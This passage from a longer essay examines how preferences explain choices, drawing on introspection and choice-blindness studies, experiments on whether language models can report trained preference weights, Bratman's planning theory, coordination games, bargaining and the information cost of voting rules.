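To learn what made Nadia take the tea, he needs to know what in her produced the choice, and the cause need not be an explicit preference. It was an implicit preference if she reached for the teapot out of habit, or an encoded value if she took the drink with the highest stored value. "She prefers tea" can be true in either case. But even when true, it doesn't explain her choice if she took the tea only because the teapot was nearer.

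In 1963 Donald Davidson used this kind of gap to argue that people's reasons explain their actions by causing them. Suppose Nadia visits an aunt whom she loves and who might lend her money. Either motive would make sense of the visit. If she went only for the money, her love was *a* reason to go but not the reason *why* she went. Davidson thought that only causation could account for the difference. In his model, a reason combines a belief with something like a preference. In Brandom's example, someone who believes that it is raining and that only an umbrella will keep her dry has a reason to open one only if she also prefers to stay dry.

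Davidson later noticed that causation isn't enough. A climber might want to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and believe that letting go would achieve this. If this thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip, his belief and desire have caused him to let go, but he didn't do it for that reason, or even on purpose. So a preference has to cause a choice in the right way, presumably by helping to select it. Philosophers still disagree about how to define the right way.

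Explaining Nadia's choice doesn't settle whether she had a *good* reason for it. Brandom argues that an inclination can cause a choice but doesn't by itself supply a reason for it. Somebody who says "I just wanted to" is declining to give one. He thinks that people who state a preference do more than describe an inclination, because they also commit themselves to a pattern of reasoning. If Nadia says she prefers Bach to Brahms, then whenever she must choose between an action that would get her Bach and one that would get her Brahms, she is committed to choosing the first unless another commitment competes.

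On this view, people can state preferences they aren't inclined to act on, much as they can make promises they aren't inclined to keep. They can also take on conflicting commitments. A father can promise a friend a lift to the airport at ten and his son a lift to rowing practice at the same time, but he can't be entitled to both promises. Brandom says the same of a smoker who states a preference for not smoking and keeps smoking, and concludes that the smoker isn't acting for reasons at all until he resolves the conflict. This seems too strong, because the pleasure of a cigarette is still some reason to smoke it.

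A preference can justify a choice in this way only if the agent can put it into words and use it as a premise, which isn't necessary for a preference to predict or cause a choice. But people can sometimes justify a choice without citing a preference. A bank employee might explain why he wears a tie by saying that the bank requires one. Someone who thinks all reasons depend on preferences will add that he prefers to keep his job, but on the view Brandom favours, the rule can be a sufficient reason. Nadia's best justification may be that coffee keeps her awake, which is a fact about coffee, and her preference shows only that this fact matters to her.

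She could think of that justification an hour after drinking the tea, and it would be just as good. But if she offers it as the cause of her choice, it must have influenced her when she chose. Psychologists have mostly studied claims about what caused a choice.

### Shoppers and stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known study, they asked shoppers to judge articles of clothing laid out in a row, including identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favoured whatever was on the right, by four to one over whatever was on the left according to *The limits of introspection*, an online essay about this research. When asked why, they talked about the fabric. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, none mentioned position, and nearly all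 denied that it had affected them.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people work out why they chose something from general ideas about what makes such choices likely. Good fabric is a plausible reason for choosing a pair of stockings, but the pair's position on the right isn't. If they are right, people will often explain their choices correctly, because the plausible cause is often the real one. But they will know no more about why they chose than an outsider with the same general ideas.

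*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics who cite the stockings are wrong about what introspection is supposed to detect. The cause of a choice is different from the cause of that cause. Suppose a shopper looked along the row from left to right, and the last pair seemed finest to her. If she says she chose it because it seemed finest, she may be right about what moved her. She is wrong that it was the finest and doesn't know why it seemed so, but a mistaken impression can still cause a choice.

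The study also can't show which shoppers were wrong. If position made no difference, about a quarter of shoppers would still take the right-hand pair from a row of four. Position must have influenced some of those who took it, but not necessarily all.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Lars Hall and Petter Johansson, psychologists at Lund University, developed a method that uses a card trick to catch people making the mistake. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observe that the 1977 article was enormously influential but left no continuing programme of experiments.

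In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen picture across the table and asked why the participant had chosen it. In three pairs, he secretly handed over the rejected picture instead.

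The researchers excluded two people who had seen through the trick because of a clumsy performance, which left 354 switches to analyse. Participants noticed 46 of these, or 13 per cent, at the time. The researchers then interviewed everyone and counted a switch as detected even if the participant also pointed to unswitched pictures, but the total was still no more than 26 per cent. Participants detected more switches when they had unlimited time, but not when the two faces were less alike. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have noticed a switch like this.

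Independent raters then compared explanations of switched and unswitched choices and found them about equally long, detailed, emotional and confident. Some participants cited features that only the switched-in face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so a preference for those features can't have caused the choice. Others described the face they had picked, praising a smile although the woman in the switched-in picture was solemn. These participants had apparently kept some record of their original reasons and drew on it even with the wrong face in front of them.

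The data from Johansson and colleagues don't require the radical conclusion, which they mention, that people invent most of their explanations, including those for choices nobody has tampered with. True and false explanations that sound alike show only that a listener can't tell which are which. The participants also had good reason to think they had chosen the face in their hand, since pictures don't normally change on the way across a table. Their mistake may therefore lie partly in memory or attention. The researchers say they have no doubt that most participants would have caught the switches if they had been looking for them.

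Similar effects occur with things people buy, which participants may have cared about more than which stranger was prettier. Tasters who chose between two jams or two teas detected at most a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions, and reports that many people miss the manipulation even after researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants made the reverse error. They confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement, and their later preferences shifted as a result. People seem to infer what they chose partly from what their hands did, as Carla would if she inferred her taste in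 drinks from what she remembered drinking.

### When people know their own weights

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an informed observer should be able to explain a person's choices as well as that person can. Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. The options varied in nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices.

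For the average participant, the correlation between the two (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers saw all of somebody else's choices and earned more money if they described that person's weights accurately. Their average correlations were only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the people who had made the choices knew something the choices didn't reveal.

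This result surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average guess was 0.44. Three of them guessed 0.80 and none guessed higher.

Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Some had added up all the attributes, while others had used a shortcut, such as looking only at the most important one. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified their method correctly, compared with the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing. Only 40 per cent had added up all the attributes, which casts doubt on older research that made people look ignorant of their own weights, because that research assumed that everybody combines attributes this way.

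These results don't quite contradict the stocking study. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, then asked about attributes they had been comparing on purpose, whereas the shoppers weren't comparing positions. Someone may know fairly well how much she cares about size and traffic noise but have no idea that she tends to pick whichever home she sees last.

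The 2025 studies also measured knowledge of a pattern across 100 choices, whereas Johansson's participants explained one choice at a time. A person can know the pattern and still be wrong about why they made a particular choice. Nadia does give weight to her sleep, but it may not have affected her choice on the evening when the teapot was nearer.

### When asking changes the answer

In the cases so far, people had a preference before they were asked about it, and the problem was whether they could report it. Sometimes the question helps determine the preference. In experiments that began in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar expected values. One bet gave a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large one. For example, the first might be a 90 per cent chance of €4 and the second a 20 per cent chance of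 €18, so each pays €3.60 on average.

Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. If Bruno chooses the safer bet but would sell it for €3.50 and the long shot for €4.50, the safer bet ranks higher by his choice but lower by his prices. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments had given people too little reason to think carefully. In 1979 they ran their own experiments with stricter controls and found the same reversals.

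A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the amounts of money when they name a price, and give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose. If Bruno says he chose a bet because he prefers the safer one, that may be true of his choice, but it would be a poor guide to the prices he names.

Asking people for reasons can change the preferences they report and the choices they make. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than students who just tasted and rated. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who rated every attribute of every course both made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither.

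However, a student who disagrees with experts about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake. If preferences aren't beliefs about what is good, her ranking doesn't have to match theirs. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this objection by measuring people's own satisfaction. They let students choose a poster to take home, and some weeks later those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less happy with their choice. They suggest that people who look for reasons may think of some that conflict with how they feel, because those reasons come to mind easily, and then change their attitude to fit. They grant that the new attitude could sometimes be better informed. The students' reasons may even have caused their choices, but only because the researchers had asked for reasons first.

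Slovic and others concluded from findings like these that people often *construct* their preferences when they need them. Bruno builds an answer from whatever the question makes prominent instead of looking up a ranking. Explanations that cite a preference can still be true. A preference for the safer bet could have caused his choice if he constructed it while choosing, but not if he constructed it afterwards, when somebody asked him why.

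Plott's later reply was that people discover stable preferences through practice. They may well give confused answers about an unfamiliar bet with an unfamiliar price, but they come to choose more consistently when they face the same kind of decision repeatedly and live with the results. Some preferences, such as for €20 over €10, need no practice. Both views fit the earlier distinction between gaps in a ranking that reflection could fill in only one way and gaps that it could fill in several. People have no preference left to construct when they choose between €20 and €10, but they may have a good deal to construct when they choose between two bets that trade chance against money. Morris and colleagues' participants fall somewhere between, because their choices among homes were consistent enough to fit a set of weights, though they might have settled on those weights during the first few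 choices.

### Models trained to have preferences

Researchers have to infer the weights behind a person's choices from the choices themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead trained preferences into language models, so the researchers knew in advance what the models should report. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Macbeth might strongly favour high ceilings and mildly dislike floor space.

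They then trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and a smaller version, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never included the weights. Afterwards, the researchers had each model make new choices for the characters and, in separate conversations, asked it how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers set and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
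| Weights the model used and weights it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the trained model used and weights the untrained model reported | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and the untrained models' reports confirm this. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights by looking back at their own choices, since each report came in a fresh conversation. Training in reporting also helped with characters whose preferences the researchers had never set, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in the larger model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller one.

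A correlation of about 0.5 leaves most of the variation in the weights unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open how the models produced their reports. Training on a character's choices may have separately taught the models to describe that character correctly, without any introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) stress this possibility. Their strong sense of introspection requires a system to represent its own internal states as such, and accurate reports alone can't establish that it does.

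People may not always meet this standard either. Nadia can know that she prefers tea without observing herself choose it, and that knowledge is often enough to explain her choice correctly. But it is knowledge of what she usually prefers, so it will mislead her on an evening when something else caused her choice.

### An accurate report can still be a coincidence

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) distinguish whether a model's report matches its choices from whether the report arises from the process that produces them. A report could match the choices without arising from that process. The model would then be a "correct confabulator", like a shopper who makes up a reason for buying something and happens to be right.

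The researchers repeated the training on Qwen3, a family of models whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. Early in training, the largest model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the weights the researchers had set, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately.

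To find out what had changed, the researchers switched off parts of what the model had learned. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the later, accurate version depended on learned preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one did. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough. In support of this, they let a medium-sized model that normally reported badly learn only in the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports improved markedly.

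They also built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported them accurately. The researchers estimated how much each learned component contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. These two sets of contributions were more alike in the models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the others. The ranges overlapped, so the measure is better for distinguishing groups of models than individual ones. The preferences were also much simpler than most of Nadia's.

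Even so, the contrast closely resembles one of the tests for an explicit preference, which is whether more than one process can read it. In the early models, the process that chose could use the learned weights but the process that reported apparently couldn't, so the reports had to be based on something else. An agent like this will still explain itself fluently when asked, because producing a plausible explanation doesn't require access to the preference. Its explanation is true only if the preference it cites helped to produce the choice, and for that truth not to be luck, the explanation must also depend on the same preference.

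Nadia says she took tea because coffee keeps her awake. Her host can't switch off parts of her brain to test this explanation, but he can run a rougher test by offering her decaffeinated coffee the next evening. If she accepts, her explanation was probably right. If she still takes tea, she may also prefer the taste, or she may have taken tea out of habit the first time and added the reason afterwards.

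If she chose out of habit that evening, her remark explained the choice falsely, but in Brandom's terms it also committed her to something. If she starts checking whether drinks contain caffeine and choosing accordingly, the same explanation will be true of her later choices.

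## Coordinating with one's later self and with other agents

When Nadia tells her host that coffee keeps her awake, he can buy something else before her next visit. He is relying on what she will choose later. She also relies on her later choices when she books a train or promises to meet someone. Both of them need to know what she will do, but it isn't obvious that either needs to know what she prefers.

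### Settling a question in advance

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding everything when the time comes. One reason is that they may have little time to deliberate when they have to act. They also need each action to fit with their other actions and with other people's.

In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and hasn't decided how to get to the airport. He rules out an afternoon limousine because he plans to meet an old friend then. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

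While his plan stands, he doesn't ask whether flying on Sunday is better than flying on Monday. The plan gives him a problem to solve and excludes solutions that conflict with his other plans. It has to be explicit because he uses it to look for transport, to rule out the limousine and to arrange for his spouse to meet him. He still needs preferences to choose between the taxi and the bus, but these could be much less explicit, and an encoded value for each option would be enough.

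An intention can also cover a whole class of cases, and Bratman calls such an intention a policy. Nadia might adopt a policy of drinking no coffee on weeknights. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) includes policies about how much weight to give a consideration. For example, Nadia might give sleep more weight than taste before a working day. She could apply this policy to drinks she has never compared, just as she could apply the ranking of combinations in Dietrich and List's theory. A policy about weights is therefore hard to distinguish from an explicit preference, except that she can adopt the policy by deciding to.

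A plan can settle a question that no preference settles. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. Suppose he finds the values behind the two choices impossible to compare. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to leave. Each decision follows a value he holds, so neither is wrong on its own. But Bratman thinks the young man governs his own life over time less than he would have if he had kept to his first decision.

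Bratman compares one person at different times with several people acting together. Someone who decides in the morning how to answer questions at an evening interview expects to still have that intention in the evening and to fill in its details then. At the interview, she treats her answers as carrying out her earlier decision. Partners in a joint activity rely on each other's intentions in a similar way. Bratman doesn't think of the one-person case as a bargain between earlier and later selves, because the earlier self is no longer there to respond if the later one breaks it.

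Sartre's young man has no preference to consult if he reconsiders, and an observer who inferred one from his staying at home would be wrong. Someone who keeps switching between two courses of action can make some of the sacrifices each requires and complete neither. Like the pizza committee, he can protect himself from this by sticking with his current course.

### When to reopen a plan

Most plans rest on preferences, and the world may change before the agent carries them out. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report of the agent's judgement, based on what she knows so far. On that view, a plan has no force once the judgement behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this view underrates how useful stable plans are.

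Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she might choose the concert. Say the concert would now give her an evening worth €10 more to her, but she would give up €15 to avoid working out the alternative, changing her other arrangements and arriving late. She does better to go in without reconsidering, even though reconsidering would have changed her mind.

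An agent usually can't work out these figures without doing much of the thinking she wants to avoid. Bratman says people therefore rely mostly on habits, and that a habit of reconsidering is reasonable if it serves the agent's desires well enough in the long run. But if it becomes obvious to her that she would gain on balance by changing her plan, she should reconsider whatever her habits are, unless she has a reason to distrust her judgement.

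Designers of artificial planners have to specify what should make an agent reconsider its plans. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* considers agents that ignore any option incompatible with their plans unless something overrides this default. The test for an override has to take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent could just deliberate from scratch every time. The test therefore can't compare how desirable the new option and the planned one are overall, since deliberation consists largely of such comparisons.

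Cariani's test compares options on single features that the agent already knows, such as price. Suppose the agent plans to buy a €30 theatre ticket and will reconsider only if an alternative saves it more than €10. It would then keep its plan if it could go to a concert for €25, but reconsider if the concert cost €15. After weighing everything, it may still choose the theatre.

To use this test, the agent needs some record of which features matter to it. Cariani suggests that it could deliberate with one utility function and use a rough model of that function to decide when to deliberate. The model needn't describe how the agent arrives at its utilities, as long as it usually picks out the options worth considering. So even an agent that chooses by encoded values might benefit from an explicit, approximate account of its preferences. This is still a proposal, and Cariani calls for simulations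 to compare it with the alternatives. He describes earlier simulations by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, whose agents reconsidered at fixed intervals and needed no such record. Agents that never reopened a plan did best when their surroundings changed slowly, and those that reconsidered at every step did best when the changes were very fast.

A puzzle by Gregory Kavka raises most clearly the question of whether a plan ultimately depends on preferences. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make you ill but won't kill you. The money arrives in the morning. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and you can foresee this at midnight, so it seems you can't form the intention. Edward McClennen, a philosopher who studies choice over time, recommends being *resolute*. If you would do better with a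 policy of carrying out such plans, you should adopt it and then drink the toxin.

Bratman disagrees. He thinks plans matter because planning helps people satisfy their rational desires, so a plan can't require someone to act against those desires when the conflict is obvious to her. On his view, an agent follows her plan instead of her preference only until she has good reason to reopen the question, and then she acts on the preference. McClennen's resolute agent can keep following the plan even then.

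Bratman conjectures that the answer may be different for someone designing a machine. The designer can build in whatever habits work best over the machine's lifetime, including resolute ones. The machine only has to follow these habits, because the designer has already compared their results.

### Coordinating without stating anything

Bratman also considers two people who plan to meet for lunch. Each wants to know how readily the other drops such plans, because there is little point in keeping an appointment with someone who reconsiders at every opportunity. The other's record of keeping lunch plans may predict this better than any statement of preference.

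David Lewis built a theory of coordination on people's expectations of one another in his book *Convention* (1969). In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to end without warning after three minutes. The two people could not reconnect if both waited, or if both called back and got a busy signal. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller calls back. Roughly, a regularity like this is a *convention* if almost everyone follows it, expects others to follow it and prefers to follow it as long as the others do, although a different regularity would also have worked. Residents didn't have to state their preferences to follow the convention, because they could learn what to expect from earlier calls.

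People can sometimes coordinate without any precedent. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) reports asking people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner they couldn't talk to. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. When he asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged it, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. An option that stands out to everyone in this way is a *focal point*. Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, connects focal points with the agreement people know they would reach if they could talk. People can choose Grand Central Station without liking it, and someone who goes to the park because they prefer it will probably miss the other person.

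In *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (2016), Bolander, Engesser and colleagues studied agents that have neither a convention nor a focal point. The agents share a goal, but each makes its own plan. In one example, a chess piece stands in the middle of a row of five squares, and the goal is to get it to either end. One agent can only move the piece left, the other can only move it right, and both know all of this.

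If both agents are *lazy*, preferring plans in which the other one acts, neither moves. If both simply prefer to act themselves, they may push the piece left and right for ever. They succeed if each looks for the shortest plan and favours its own actions only when plans are equally short. Once the piece has moved one square left, it is one square from the left end and three from the right, so the other agent has no reason to move it back. Bolander and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always reach a solvable goal if they have the same information and their plans cover every solvable situation that could arise.

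This guarantee fails when each agent knows only part of the goal. Suppose one agent knows only that the left end counts as a target, and the other knows only that the right end does. Each pushes the piece towards the end it is sure of, and changing how eager they are doesn't help, because neither knows what the other is aiming at.

A simple announcement can give agents enough information about each other's goals to coordinate. In another example, two robots have to pass each other on a small grid, and each knows its own destination but not the other's. Both can reach their destinations if the first to arrive announces that it has, perhaps by visibly switching itself off. They take seven moves, compared with five if both had known both destinations from the start. Bolander and colleagues suggest that actions could sometimes replace announcements. If each agent knew how the other planned, one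 could infer from the other's first push to the left that the left end was a target, much as an economist infers a preference from behaviour.

### When both already know

Knowing each other's preferences may not be enough for agents to coordinate. In the game *Hi-Lo*, two players each choose High or Low without communicating, and both know the payoffs.

| | The other chooses High | The other chooses Low |
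|---|---|---|
| **You choose High** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **You choose Low** | 0 each | 1 each |

Choosing High is hard to justify by expected utility alone, even though it seems the obvious choice. Let *p* be the probability that the other player chooses High. Then High is worth 2*p* to you and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so you should choose High if *p* is more than 1/3. The other player is in the same position. Her choice depends on how likely she thinks you are to choose High, and that depends on what she thinks you expect of her. If each of you confidently expected Low, then Low would be the rational choice for both. Weirich notes that the problem remains even if both players know that both are rational, and know that they both know it.

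The economist Robert Sugden proposed a solution in *Team Preferences* (2000). Each player can ask "What should *we* do?" instead of "What should I do, given what she will do?" The team ranks pairs of choices, and the pair in which both choose High comes first. Each player then does her part in that pair without working out *p*. Sugden thinks a player needs some confidence that the other is also reasoning as a member of the team before she reasons this way herself.

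Weirich objects to a similar theory by Michael Bacharach because someone who reasons for a team may have to act against her own fully considered preferences, which is hard to defend as rational. This objection matters for other games, but the conflict doesn't arise in Hi-Lo, where the team and both players rank the outcomes in the same order. In Weirich's own solution, players reason as individuals, first about what to intend and then about what to do. If a player forms an intention to choose High and her partner can foresee this, the partner has a reason to choose High too. Weirich has to assume that the players know enough about each other for this to work, and he doesn't explain how they came to know it.

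To reason as Sugden describes, a player must be able to use "it is best if we both choose High" as a premise, so she needs an explicit preference about what the pair does. But two players who always pick the option with the bigger number would match just as well, and an observer could credit them with a joint goal that neither of them represents. Dastani and van der Torre's *Wat is a Joint Goal?* proves a similar result for a formal model of agents with beliefs and desires. When no agent in the model could do better by changing only its own decision, the group acts as if it were maximising joint goals.

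### Two friends and two cafés

Stating preferences helps most when people want to coordinate but don't know what the others would like. Suppose Nadia and Omar want to meet at café X or café Y. Each is equally likely to favour either café, independently of the other, and each knows only their own favourite. Each gets a payoff of 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other café, and 0 if they don't meet. They could follow any of three rules.

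| Rule | Total if their favourites match | Total if they differ | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each goes to their own favourite | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Both always go to X | 4 if both favour X, 2 if both favour Y | 3 | 3 |
| Both state their favourites, and go to X if they differ | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Always going to X is a convention in Lewis's sense, and it adds 1 to the expected total without either of them stating anything. Stating their favourites adds another 0.5, which comes entirely from the one case in four in which both favour Y. In that case, the convention could have them meeting at X for years, and nothing in their behaviour would reveal that they both prefer Y.

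Neither gains by lying if the other tells the truth. Suppose Nadia favours Y. If she says so, they go to Y when Omar favours it too and to X otherwise, so she can expect (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If she claims to favour X, they always go to X and she gets 1. If she does favour X and says so, they go to X whatever Omar says, and she gets 2. If she claims to favour Y instead, they go to Y half the time, and she can expect 1.5. The same calculation holds for Omar. Once they have spoken, neither can gain by going to the other café, because they would be there alone.

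They could reach the same total with less disclosure. If only Nadia named her favourite and both went there, the total would still be 4 when their favourites match and 3 when they differ. She wouldn't even have to state a preference, since "I'll be at Y" would be enough. But she would get 2 every time, while Omar would average 1.5. If both state their favourites, the total here is no higher, but it is divided more equally, with each averaging 1.75.

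The friends benefit from answering honestly because of how they use the answers. If they settled differences by asking who cared more, each would have a reason to exaggerate, as voters sometimes do.

### When it pays to keep a preference private

Nadia and Omar both lose if they fail to meet, and neither can use the other's answer to get a better deal. A buyer and a seller also both lose if they fail to agree, but they want different prices. Suppose a homeowner would sell her house for anything above $10,000 and makes a single offer. She thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $16,000 or $20,000, and that he will pay any price up to it. If she asks for $16,000, she is sure to sell and gains $6,000. If she asks for $20,000, she has a 50% chance of gaining $10,000, so she gains $5,000 on average. She therefore asks for $16,000, and a buyer with a limit of $20,000 gains $4,000. If he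 had told her his limit, she would have asked for $20,000 and he would have gained nothing.

The house is sold either way, so disclosure would only move 4 from the buyer to the seller. In other cases, secrecy prevents a sale. If the two possible limits were 12 and 20, the seller would ask for 20, because a 50% chance of gaining 10 is better than a sure gain of 2. A buyer with a limit of 12 would then not buy the house, although both would have gained from a price of 11. Telling the seller his limit wouldn't help unless he could prove it, because a buyer with a limit of 20 would also want to claim that his limit was 12.

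Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* also considers a buyer who the seller knows would pay 20 for a house. If he announces that he will not pay more than 16, she has little reason to believe him unless he can bind himself. Schelling imagines that the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit 5 if he pays more than 16. A price of 17 would then cost him 22, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. He can now get the house for 16 by truthfully telling the seller that he won't pay more.

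The bet helps the buyer by taking away his freedom to pay a little more. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling quotes his earlier remark that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". The tactic is risky because the seller can use it too. If she has already bound herself to accept no less than 18, they can't make a deal, even though both would have gained from any price between 10 and 20.

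A plan of the kind Bratman defends wouldn't protect the buyer as well as the bet does. Suppose he intends to stop at 16 but hasn't made the bet, and the seller refuses to go below 17. He can easily see that paying 17 is better than losing the house, so he should reconsider and pay. A seller who knows this will hold out. A resolute buyer of McClennen's kind could do without the bet if the seller could tell he was resolute.

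## Expressing preferences in collective decisions

A buyer and a seller who can't agree on a price can both walk away. The members of a housing cooperative can't do this when they decide what to do with their shared courtyard, because even leaving it as it is would be a decision that applies to all of them. They need a procedure for turning their individual preferences into a single decision, and what they have to state about those preferences depends on the procedure.

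### How much a ballot contains

Suppose the cooperative has ten proposals for the courtyard. We can measure a ballot's information in *bits*. One bit records the answer to a yes-or-no question, and b bits can distinguish 2ᵇ ballots.

| What each member states | Possible ballots | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One favourite | 10 | log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 |
| Approval or not, for each proposal | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 10 |
| A ranking of all ten, without ties | 10! = 3,628,800 | log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 |

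We can infer from a member's ranking of the proposals which one she would choose if she had a single vote, but not which ones she would approve. Of two members with the same ranking, one might approve two proposals and the other seven. Approving a proposal means comparing it with some standard, so a member who has only a goal, such as somewhere for children to play, can fill in an approval ballot without ranking the proposals.

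Full rankings often contain more information than the procedure needs. In an *instant runoff*, the proposal with the fewest first places drops out, its supporters' votes move to their next choices, and this continues until one proposal has a majority. Instead of collecting complete rankings at the start, the organisers could ask each member for one choice, then ask for another only if that choice drops out. Endriss (2010), in *Information and Communication in Voting*, explains why this requires much less information. With ten proposals, the least popular has at most a tenth of the votes, so at most a tenth of the members have to name another. When nine remain, at most a ninth do. Summed over all rounds, members name fewer than 2.5 proposals each on average, which takes about 8 bits. A member whose choices keep dropping out may still have to reveal almost her whole ranking.

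*Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) calculates how much voters must reveal under eleven voting rules. The measure is the number of bits voters send in the worst case, using the most efficient procedure that always finds the right winner. The table shows how this number grows for some of the rules as the number of options, m, increases. The last column gives each expression's value for 1,000 options, ignoring constant factors.

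| Voting rule | Growth in bits per voter | With 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Most first places wins, with or without a runoff between the top two | log m | 10 |
| Instant runoff | (log m)² | 100 |
| Approval, or a knockout of pairwise votes | m | 1,000 |
| Borda, which gives points for each place in a ranking | m log m | 10,000 |

For the instant runoff, Conitzer and Sandholm had a procedure that achieved this figure, but they couldn't rule out one that needed far fewer bits. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026) ruled it out in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*. They constructed a large set of elections that all have the same winner. For any two of these elections, taking some voters' ballots from one and the remaining voters' ballots from the other can produce a different winner. If voters sent the same messages in both elections, they would also send them in the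 mixed election, and the procedure would declare the wrong winner. Each election in the set therefore needs a different series of messages, so the size of the set gives a minimum number of bits.

de Panafieu and colleagues argue that this cost matters more in practice than the cost of counting, because a computer does the counting while people have to answer the questions. Voters who face too many questions may give up or answer carelessly. They may also construct the lower half of a ranking on the spot.

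Organisers can sometimes stop asking for preferences early. Endriss calls an option a *possible winner* if it wins under some way of completing the ballots, and a *necessary winner* if it wins under every way. Once six of eleven members have named the playground as their favourite, it is a necessary winner of a simple vote, and the other five don't need to answer. Recognising this moment can be hard. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Vote Elicitation* that for the instant runoff, even knowing when to stop asking is NP-complete. They also found that asking in stages gives voters new ways to vote strategically. For example, a member who is asked for her second favourite learns that her first has been eliminated.

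### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose the choice has narrowed to a playground, a vegetable garden and a bicycle shed, and only three members turn up to vote.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | playground | garden | shed |
| Omar | garden | shed | playground |
| Petra | shed | playground | garden |

Nadia and Petra prefer the playground to the garden. Nadia and Omar prefer the garden to the shed. Omar and Petra prefer the shed to the playground. Each member's ranking is complete and transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, like Carla's preferences among drinks. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions. The conditions are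 that the rule respects unanimous preferences, ranks each pair of options using only the members' rankings of that pair, and doesn't simply copy one member's ranking.

The three can still reach a decision by holding a knockout. If they vote first between the playground and the garden, and then between the winner and the shed, the playground beats the garden but loses to the shed, which is Nadia's last choice. If she foresees this, she can vote in the first round for the garden, her second choice, instead of the playground, her favourite. The garden then wins both rounds with her vote and Omar's.

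A ballot is therefore a message that may differ from the voter's preference. An observer who inferred from Nadia's first vote that she prefers the garden to the playground would be wrong. An observer could also be wrong about Tony's preference, because he thought his favourite restaurant was closed.

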